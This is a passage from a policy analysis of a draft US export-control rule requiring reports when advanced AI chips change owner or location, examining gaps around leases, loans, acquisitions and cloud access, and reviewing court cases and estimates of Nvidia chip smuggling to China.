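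US commercial law already has a test for whether a lease is really a sale. The Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted for business transactions, treats a lease as a sale on credit if the lessee can't cancel it and can buy the goods at the end for a nominal sum. BIS could use the same test. A non-cancellable lease with a one-dollar purchase option would then count as a sale, but a real lease, in which the owner expects to get valuable equipment back, would not.

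The draft also would not cover long contracts for computing power. Boost Run, a cloud company, will provide the AI developer Cohere with dedicated GPUs for five years under a $525.6 million contract, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* (2026). Cohere will decide what to run on the GPUs but will not own them. Nothing about the arrangement is suspicious, but the draft would not require a report of it, or of a similar contract with a customer BIS worried about.

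Investors can separate title from use even further by setting up a special-purpose company, which exists only to buy GPUs and lease them to one AI developer. If the company is foreign, the supplier's report would name it as the owner, but BIS might not recognize it. The draft also asks for the site's operator, so the report would name the developer if it ran the site, but not if it used the GPUs remotely. A column for the main user would fix this with little extra work, since a company that leases all its chips to one customer knows who the customer is.

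### Loans, repossession and takeovers

Borrowing money against GPUs changes neither their owner nor their address, so nobody would report it under the draft. The loan may still leave a public record, because a lender in the United States normally protects its claim by filing a notice with a state office. The notice names the borrower and describes the collateral, but the description can be as vague as "all equipment". These notices could therefore help BIS find companies with large numbers of GPUs, but they would seldom identify particular chips.

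The loan matters more if the borrower stops paying. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the borrower still owns the goods after the lender seizes them. Title passes later, usually when the lender sells them. The draft makes the owner before the transfer responsible for the report, so the duty falls on the borrower who has just defaulted. A failing cloud company may have no staff left to file the report. The lender has the serial numbers, arranges the sale and wants to stay in business, but has no duty to report.

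Insolvency raises the same problem on a larger scale. An administrator might sell a cloud company's servers in lots or sell the company as a going concern. Selling in lots would change who owns the servers, and would produce perhaps hundreds of rows of data if the administrator took on the company's duty to report. BIS could close this gap by making whoever controls the sale, including lenders and administrators, responsible for reporting it.

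Selling the whole company is harder to report. Suppose a Chinese company buys all the shares in the Singapore cloud company. The cloud company still owns the servers, at the same address, but its new parent can decide who uses them. Under the draft, mergers and acquisitions "may" count as ownership changes if they lead to "a new entity gaining control over the item". The cloud company could argue that "may" leaves the choice to BIS and that nobody has to report the sale until BIS decides.

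Even a company that did report would tell BIS very little. The spreadsheet has a column for the name of the owner after the transfer, which is still the cloud company, but no column for a parent. An employee could therefore fill in every field correctly without mentioning the buyer. Gun trusts posed a similar problem because they could pass ATF's checks and then add a trustee.

Partial purchases are harder still. A buyer with 60 percent of the shares can usually appoint the directors, but whether a buyer with 33 percent controls the company depends on who owns the rest and what the shareholders have agreed. BIS could require a report whenever the ultimate parent changes or anyone's stake passes a fixed threshold, such as 25 percent. Investors would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, but it would be clearer than a case-by-case test of control.

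### The export rules follow the user

The Export Administration Regulations already contain a different definition. They treat a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country as an in-country transfer, whoever holds title. In some cases this gives the opposite result from the draft:

| Event within Singapore | Change under the draft? | In-country transfer under the export rules? |
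|---|---|---|
| Another company leases the servers and runs them in the same building | No | Yes, because the end user changes |
| A finance company buys the servers and leases them back | Yes | Probably not, because the same company uses them |
| The owner moves the servers to the building next door | Yes | No, if their use stays the same |
| A foreign company buys the owner | Perhaps | Only if the end use or end user changes |

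The export definition is better suited to leases because it depends on who uses the hardware. But it determines when a license may be needed and doesn't require a general report, so a company that wrongly believes, or pretends to believe, that it needs no license files nothing. A notification rule could combine the two definitions by requiring a report when the owner, the end user or the country changes.

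Another question is whether a cloud customer counts as an end user. Tom's Hardware, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a California server maker, and servers containing them went to a company in Jakarta, which operated them for INF Tech to use remotely. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, though that was before the November 2026 rule required licenses for some remote access.

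The Jakarta deal involved 32 racks. If BIS counted racks as items, the shipment to Indonesia would have been well below the draft's threshold of 100. If it counted GPUs, someone would have had to report the shipment, and BIS would have learned the name of the Jakarta company. No one would have had to name INF Tech in either case.

Requiring reports on every cloud customer would be impractical, because customers can rent a GPU for an hour. BIS could require reports only on customers who reserve a large block of GPUs for, say, 90 days or more. That would cover a contract like Cohere's and exclude a student who rents one card for an afternoon.

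### Two Chinese-owned buyers in California

A foreign company can set up a US subsidiary and control its chips without acquiring an existing company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in November that at least two of Nvidia's California customers, RiCloud AI and Aivres, had Chinese owners. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported that some of the US-based companies with Chinese owners had then leased or sold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

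The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026). Selling a server in California is not an export, even if the buyer has a Chinese parent company. The findings are about information missing from the sales records.

RiCloud AI, a data-center company in San Jose, is a subsidiary of Yuxing InfoTech, which is based in Shenzhen. Faisal (2026) writes in *CBS Investigation* that Nvidia's public filings class its sales to RiCloud AI as domestic. RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later a preferred partner with priority access to advanced chips. CBS News also noted that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. That is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence of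 where any server went.

Aivres has a higher rank in Nvidia's partner program and a much longer record. It used to share the name Inspur with the Chinese technology company that the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in March 2023. Aivres is not on the list. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur, but Asia Times gives Inspur's reported stake as 33 percent. If that figure is right and nobody else acts for Inspur, calling Aivres "Chinese-owned" may overstate Inspur's control over it.

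The amounts are easier to establish because exports leave trade records. Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia in the 23 months to February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis cited by Asia Times. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. Hashrate Index gives a median price of $544,280 for a new eight-GPU B300 server. At that price, $3 billion would buy about 5,500 servers with 44,000 GPUs. The real number could be quite different, since Aivres also sold racks and older Blackwell models.

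Nvidia's sales of these chips to the two companies probably would not have been reportable to BIS under the draft, which leaves out domestic sales, because both buyers are US companies on paper. Aivres's exports would have been reportable once they passed 100 items in three months. BIS would then have received serial numbers and buyers' names from Aivres, but the form would not have required Aivres to disclose who owned it.

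This is one of the easier gaps to close. Yuxing's ownership of RiCloud AI was not secret, and CBS News worked mainly from corporate filings and court records. If suppliers had to report each buyer's ultimate parent, even for domestic sales, BIS would not have to wait for journalists to find the connection. A dishonest buyer could use a nominee shareholder to conceal its parent, but it would then have to lie about its ownership in writing.

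### The whisky importer's lease

RiCloud AI's best-known customer is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer. Faisal describes a $120 million agreement, signed in 2026, to lease the importer 300 Nvidia B300 servers. Deutscher reports that the importer made a profit of $609,000 the year before, so the lease is worth almost 200 times its annual profit. A small company that spends this much on unfamiliar equipment is a plausible front for someone else, but it may also be chasing a fashionable business with investors' money, as many small listed companies have done.

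Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) was more cautious in its own announcement than later accounts were. It told investors in February that it had signed a nonbinding letter of intent with RiCloud AI on January 15. *Agencia Comercial Spirits Eyes AI Expansion with $120M Nvidia Server Lease* describes the $120 million as an estimate for about 300 servers. The letter required a $3.5 million deposit, refundable if the parties didn't reach a final agreement. A second letter concerned a site for a data center in Indonesia. In July, Agencia Comercial Spirits (2026) announced that its subsidiaries had signed contracts for construction, network equipment and maintenance there.

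The parent company's accounts offer a partial check on whether RiCloud AI had the servers. At $544,280 each, 300 servers would cost about $163 million. Yuxing InfoTech's *2026 Interim Report* (2026) lists property, plant and equipment worth HK$53.2 million, or about $6.8 million, on June 30, and purchases of only HK$180,000 in the previous six months. The segment that includes cloud computing had no revenue. The accounts are unaudited, but an error large enough to hide 300 new servers is unlikely, since they would have been worth about two thirds of the group's total assets.

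By mid-2026 the group probably didn't own the servers it had offered to lease. It may not have bought them yet, or it may have planned for a lender or a special-purpose company to hold title. The group's HK$424 million ($54 million) in trade and other receivables could include advance payments to suppliers, but not enough to pay for all 300 servers. The servers could still be delivered later.

If the servers had gone from California to Indonesia under the draft, the move of 300 machines would have passed the threshold even if BIS counted each server as one item. RiCloud AI, if it was the owner, would have had to report the serial numbers and the Indonesian site. The report would have shown no new owner, and nobody would have had to report who used the servers once they were running. If the importer had then leased them to another company in the same building, BIS would have received no further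 report.

A real lease has one safeguard that a sale lacks. The estimated rent is about three quarters of what the servers would cost new, so unless RiCloud AI got a large discount, it would need them back in working order to make money, which gives it a reason to know where they are. The safeguard disappears if the owner is part of the scheme, or if the customer pays a deposit large enough to cover the loss.

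### Are these routes larger than one-off resale?

Leases and rentals involve far more chips per deal than sales of used cards. Someone selling cards one at a time would need decades to match any of these three examples. The whisky importer's proposed lease would have involved 2,400 GPUs, assuming eight to a server. INF Tech used about 2,300. Tencent plans to lease capacity with about 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips at an Indonesian data center run by Nscale, a British cloud company. The lease is part of roughly $3 billion in agreements between Nscale and Chinese technology companies, some at an earlier stage than others, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

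The largest figure comes from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation in the United States. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in computing deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of Alibaba appears often in the records, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for computing capacity through 2028. A customer that makes such a large deposit may in effect pay for the hardware, even though Megaspeed holds title.

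But the $13.3 billion does not measure how many chips changed hands. It combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count some money twice. It also includes about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The draft would not count those agreements as ownership changes, though it would count a sale of the same servers from one subsidiary to the other.

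Large deals are also the most likely to leave a record. Listed companies announce them, lenders document them and reporters look for them, while the sale of 20 used cards leaves an invoice that nobody publishes. Sales by small resellers could add up to more than these examples suggest. If BIS counted individual GPUs, six sellers who each stayed just within the draft's limit of 400 a year could together sell as many in a year as the whisky importer's proposed lease covers, without having to report any of them.

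The comparison also depends on what BIS wants to prevent. If it wants to keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips anywhere, leases and rentals are almost certainly a bigger gap than one-off resales, because a few contracts give them access to thousands of GPUs at a time. The evidence that leases and rentals are the bigger gap is much weaker if BIS wants to keep the chips themselves out of China, because most known leases leave the hardware in Southeast Asia, where the owner can inspect it and a court may order its return.

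Servers can still change hands after a cloud company buys them. Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with Nvidia H800 chips that Chinese government filings later linked to a Shanghai AI company. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) notes that Bloomberg, which broke the story, did not report how the Shanghai company acquired them. The records cover the purchase and the later user but not how the servers got from one company to the other, as when an ATF trace ends with the first buyer of a gun that police found on someone else.

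Stricter rules on one route can also push hardware onto another. Deutscher cites a CNBC report that after the November 2026 rule, companies put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale, including thousands of B300s. The sellers had apparently meant these chips for data centers that Chinese companies use. A rule would have to cover both leases and sales to catch them, because their owners first planned to rent them out and then put them up for sale.

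## Court records: who moved diverted AI chips and at which step

Most known leases leave the chips in Southeast Asia. When chips do reach China, criminal cases are the best evidence of how they got there, because prosecutors can obtain private messages, bank records and shipping documents. In the US cases below, prosecutors mostly describe companies that bought large numbers of chips to send to China, and nobody is accused of selling off a few old cards.

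Much of this evidence is untested. An indictment contains only allegations, and a guilty plea settles the case only against the person who enters it. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases. It reports some guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't link the judgments to particular defendants. The table therefore separates what defendants have admitted from what prosecutors only allege.

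| Case | Supplier | Intermediary | Chips | Value | Where the goods left the lawful chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (alleged) | Alabama hardware distributor | Janford Realtor, a front company | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | $3.89 million in payments from China | Export from the United States |
| Houston (Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan only charged) | North Carolina supplier | Hao Global, apparently a front company | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempts | Export from the United States |
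| Los Angeles (alleged) | Unnamed | Earthmade Computer, type unclear | Nvidia servers | $300 million | Onward shipment from Malaysia |
| Super Micro (Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw and Chang only charged) | US server maker | "Company-1", acting as a front, and Sun, an individual broker | Servers with controlled Nvidia GPUs | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of servers diverted | Onward shipment from Southeast Asia |
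| Megaspeed (alleged) | US server maker | Shao's companies, acting as fronts for a cloud operator and others | More than 1,000 servers | Billions of dollars, overlapping with the Super Micro case | Orders that hid the real customer, then shipment to China |

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the first four cases, but their figures measure different things. The Tampa figure is money the defendants received, the Houston figure includes chips that never left, and the $510 million in the Super Micro case covers only a few weeks.

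### Buyers inside the United States

The Tampa case has the clearest chain of sales. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), two of the four defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, controlled Janford Realtor, which never took part in a real-estate transaction. A third defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied the GPUs through his electronics company. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

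Raymond's company, Bitworks, was an established distributor of Nvidia and AMD products. OODA Loop's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks acquired the hardware legally and then sold it to Janford. If Raymond knew where the chips were going, as prosecutors allege, the scheme began with that domestic sale. If not, he was deceived, and the first unlawful step was the export. In either case, Bitworks' records of the sale would look the same.

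In Houston, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the GPUs that Hsu and others exported or tried to export over about eight months at $160 million or more. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,300 chips. More than $50 million from China helped pay for them. Faisal adds that Hao Global, which prosecutors described as having virtually no business facilities, bought from a supplier in North Carolina.

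In connection with the Houston scheme, prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. The complaint against Gong alleges that straw purchasers obtained GPUs by claiming the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. If so, the supplier's records would name the straw purchaser rather than the actual customer, as in a straw purchase of a gun.

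There is less evidence about the Los Angeles case. Faisal reports that prosecutors charged Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer in October 2026 with shipping $300 million in servers to China through Kuala Lumpur, and mentions $176 million in wire payments. EconoTimes describes what may be the same case, without naming a defendant. In that account, the paperwork gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left the United States, because exports to those countries did not require a license at the time. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a license to ship to most buyers in either country.

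### A server maker's own staff

The Super Micro case involves far more money, and two of the defendants worked for the supplier. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the company, which is widely believed to be Super Micro, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

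The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang got executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1, which had them shipped on to China. False records helped the orders pass the manufacturer's internal checks. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but the release gives the amount diverted to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least $510 million worth.

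Sun has since pleaded guilty, on October 8, to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A November 12 plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it, according to EconoTimes. His cooperation could strengthen the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is a fugitive.

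On December 8, 2026, prosecutors expanded the same case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with $13.3 billion in recorded computing deals. The new indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang, but not Megaspeed. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) puts the number of servers at more than 1,000. Some of these may also be in the March indictment, so adding the two sets of figures could count them twice.

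Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). If prosecutors prove this, it would link diverted servers to the military use that the export controls are meant to prevent.

### Few individuals acting alone

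In these cases, individuals mainly organize and broker the deals, while companies buy the goods. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English are an exception. The Justice Department alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that they sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to send to China through Thailand. They were not trying to resell their own equipment either.

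Cases brought in Asia also involve large orders. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China. In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of misrepresenting the destination of servers worth $390 million, according to Grunewald and Fist.

A company attracts less attention than a person when placing a large order, and it can be discarded afterwards. Grunewald and Fist note that someone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did. Buying chips through a shell company therefore most resembles straw buying at a gun shop, and has little in common with sales under the exemption for private sellers.

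### Who would have had to report

Grunewald and Fist's draft notification rule, with its threshold of 100 items in three months, would have applied to the five cases as follows:

| Case | Sale to the intermediary | Shipment toward China |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa | No report, because the sale was domestic | Due if BIS counts GPUs, but not if it counts eight-GPU servers |
| Houston | No report, because the sale was domestic | Due by either count, at the estimated number of chips |
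| Los Angeles | Probably none, if the supplier was American | Due on export to Malaysia, and again on shipment to China |
| Super Micro | Due from the manufacturer | Due from Company-1 |
| Megaspeed | Due from the manufacturer if the buyer was foreign | Due from whichever company owned the servers |

Whether either Tampa export exceeded the threshold depends on whether BIS counts GPUs or servers. The 400 A100s were shipped in two exports, so the larger one contained at least 200 GPUs, twice the threshold of 100. But all 400 GPUs would fill only 50 eight-GPU servers, half the threshold.

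In all five cases, the people accused of hiding the shipment were the ones responsible for filing the report that should have named China. They would presumably have filed nothing or lied. The draft could have helped only if someone earlier in the chain, with no reason to hide the sale, had reported it.

In the Super Micro case, that would have been the manufacturer's compliance staff, whom the defendants allegedly deceived. BIS would have learned that one Southeast Asian company was buying billions of dollars' worth of servers, and could have asked what it was doing with them. Grunewald and Fist list several signs that a supposed cloud company has sent its chips elsewhere: it uses too little electricity, asks for no maintenance or has no customers for its AI services. A record of purchases would show BIS which companies to examine for these signs.

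In the Houston case, a requirement to report domestic sales would have shown BIS that a company with almost no facilities was buying expensive accelerators. This is a much stronger reason to cover domestic sales than the possibility that individuals will sell their old cards to smugglers.

BIS would need to look at a buyer's premises, finances and owners as well as its name, because a buyer can change a suspicious name. Anyone reading a report that Janford Realtor had bought hundreds of A100s might have wondered why a real-estate company wanted them. But Ho had tried to change the name to "Janford AI Solutions Realty", according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*.

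### Missing reports and false reports

If a company sends servers to China and files no report, BIS's database still lists the company as the owner and its warehouse as the location. The missing report is easy to overlook because the servers appear not to have moved. If the company instead files a false report, BIS gets a new entry with the wrong buyer or address, which someone can check.

Requiring both buyer and seller to report each sale, as the rules for radioactive sources do, would expose some missing reports of sales between companies that BIS can regulate. It would not have revealed the last step in these cases, because neither the smuggler nor the customer in China would have reported it.

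False reports can pass the same test if both parties give the same false account. The straw purchasers in the Houston complaint could have confirmed every purchase they made. Company-1 could have truthfully confirmed buying the servers and lied only about their location.

Both kinds of violation leave the chips away from their recorded location, so an inspection could in principle expose either. But in the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that members of the scheme swapped serial-number labels and presented nonworking dummy servers, both to the manufacturer's auditors and for a Commerce Department inspection. EconoTimes reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, although the real ones had allegedly already gone to China. A list of serial numbers would not have solved this problem, because the auditors came from the manufacturer and presumably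 had one.

In their draft, Grunewald and Fist ask for the "most tamper-resistant unique identifier" that someone can inspect on the device. BIS could interpret that as a number the working chip reports electronically, which a dummy could not supply. The number would prove only that the real chip was running somewhere. To confirm the location, BIS would need inspectors to read the number on site or the chip to respond to a location check. Any inspectors would need to choose the machines and run the test themselves.

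False reports do help prosecutors, who must show that a violation was willful. A company that invented a buyer cannot claim ignorance of the rule as easily as one that reported nothing. False reports would probably have made little difference in Houston or in the Super Micro case, where prosecutors already had other false documents. They would be more useful against a small reseller who had signed nothing else.

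The Megaspeed allegations suggest that even an accurate report can mislead. If one of Shao's companies bought the servers in its own name, the manufacturer would have been right to report that company as the new owner. The draft has no question about whom the owner is buying for. BIS could add one, along with a question about the buyer's parent company.

### The estimate for 2024

The court cases cover only the schemes that prosecutors know about, so adding them up would not give a total for smuggling. Grunewald and Fist estimated the whole trade for 2024 at a median of about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If they are right, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 percent.

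The estimates come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result. For the vendor route, in which shell companies buy from resellers, the simulation multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150) by average monthly sales (17 to 1,000) and by twelve. For the cloud-company route, it multiplies the number of companies (one to ten) by their yearly orders and by the share of chips they diverted.

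The model gives a 75 percent chance that the vendor route was the only major one, a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework is wrong.

Average sales per vendor matter most, because the top of that range is almost 60 times the bottom. If 75 vendors each sold 130 chips a month, both near the geometric middle of their ranges, they would move 117,000 chips a year. But at the news reports' average of 200 chips a year per vendor, 70 vendors would move only 14,000, a tenth of the median. The median therefore depends heavily on how common single orders of thousands of chips are.

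Their earlier work is another reason for caution. In October 2023, they estimated a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. Their later median estimate is eleven times that number of chips. They also concede that the model underestimates the difficulties of smuggling because it focuses on how smuggling could succeed.

The Super Micro case suggests a possible error in the other direction. Company-1 allegedly ordered directly from a server maker on a scale that fits the cloud-company route, although the indictment does not establish that it was a real cloud company. At Hashrate Index's median price for a new B300 server, $2.5 billion would buy about 37,000 GPUs, and at its price for refurbished H100 servers, about 81,000. If much of that hardware went to China in 2024, a model that gives large direct orders only a 20 percent chance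 may put the total too low. But the purchases covered two years, and the release gives a diversion figure for only one period, which was in 2025.

Grunewald and Fist quote statements in which Nvidia says that it insists its partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions" and that illicit trade would burden its business. After the December indictment, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement (Combs 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*). Widespread smuggling could hurt Nvidia by leading BIS to restrict sales to more countries, but Nvidia also earns money on the original sale wherever the chip ends up.

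### Why small sales are missing from court records

The smallest group of completed exports in these cases is the 400 A100s from Tampa. Smaller sales may be rare, or they may be common but go unnoticed. Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney who announced the Tampa case, told FOX 13 News that it would be naive to think it was an isolated incident. Press reports from 2023 described smaller deals, in which smugglers moved tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s.

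A simple calculation shows what the lack of small cases might mean. Suppose investigators have a one in 1,000 chance of noticing each diverted chip, independently of the others. They would almost certainly notice a scheme with 5,000 chips, but would have only a 2 percent chance of noticing a seller of 20. Moving 5,000 chips would take 250 such sellers, and investigators would notice about five of them. If small sellers moved as many chips in total as large schemes and prosecutors charged everyone investigators noticed, small cases should outnumber large ones.

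That counts somewhat against the idea that small sales make up most of the trade, but both assumptions are doubtful. A $50 million transfer from China attracts more attention than a payment for 20 cards, so small sellers probably face a lower risk per chip. Prosecutors also have limited time and good reason to spend it on a $160 million scheme. Washington State brought hardly any cases against private gun sellers under its background check law, even though some had openly broken it.

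The cases are also skewed toward people and companies that US authorities can reach. BIS reportedly cannot investigate freely in China, and American prosecutors may never learn of a resale between two Malaysian companies. Two of the three defendants in the December indictment are still at large, even though the alleged scheme involved billions of dollars, and a small foreign reseller faces less risk of arrest.

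Random checks would give BIS better evidence than more prosecutions would. BIS could draw 1,000 serial numbers at random from manufacturers' records of chips sold abroad and ask for proof of where each chip is now, using a method that does not depend on labels. If 5 percent could not be accounted for, the margin of sampling error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Some of the missing chips would have been scrapped or mislaid, so BIS would have to investigate each one. But the sample would include small sales as well as large ones, and investigators could count how many missing chips had last belonged to a small reseller.
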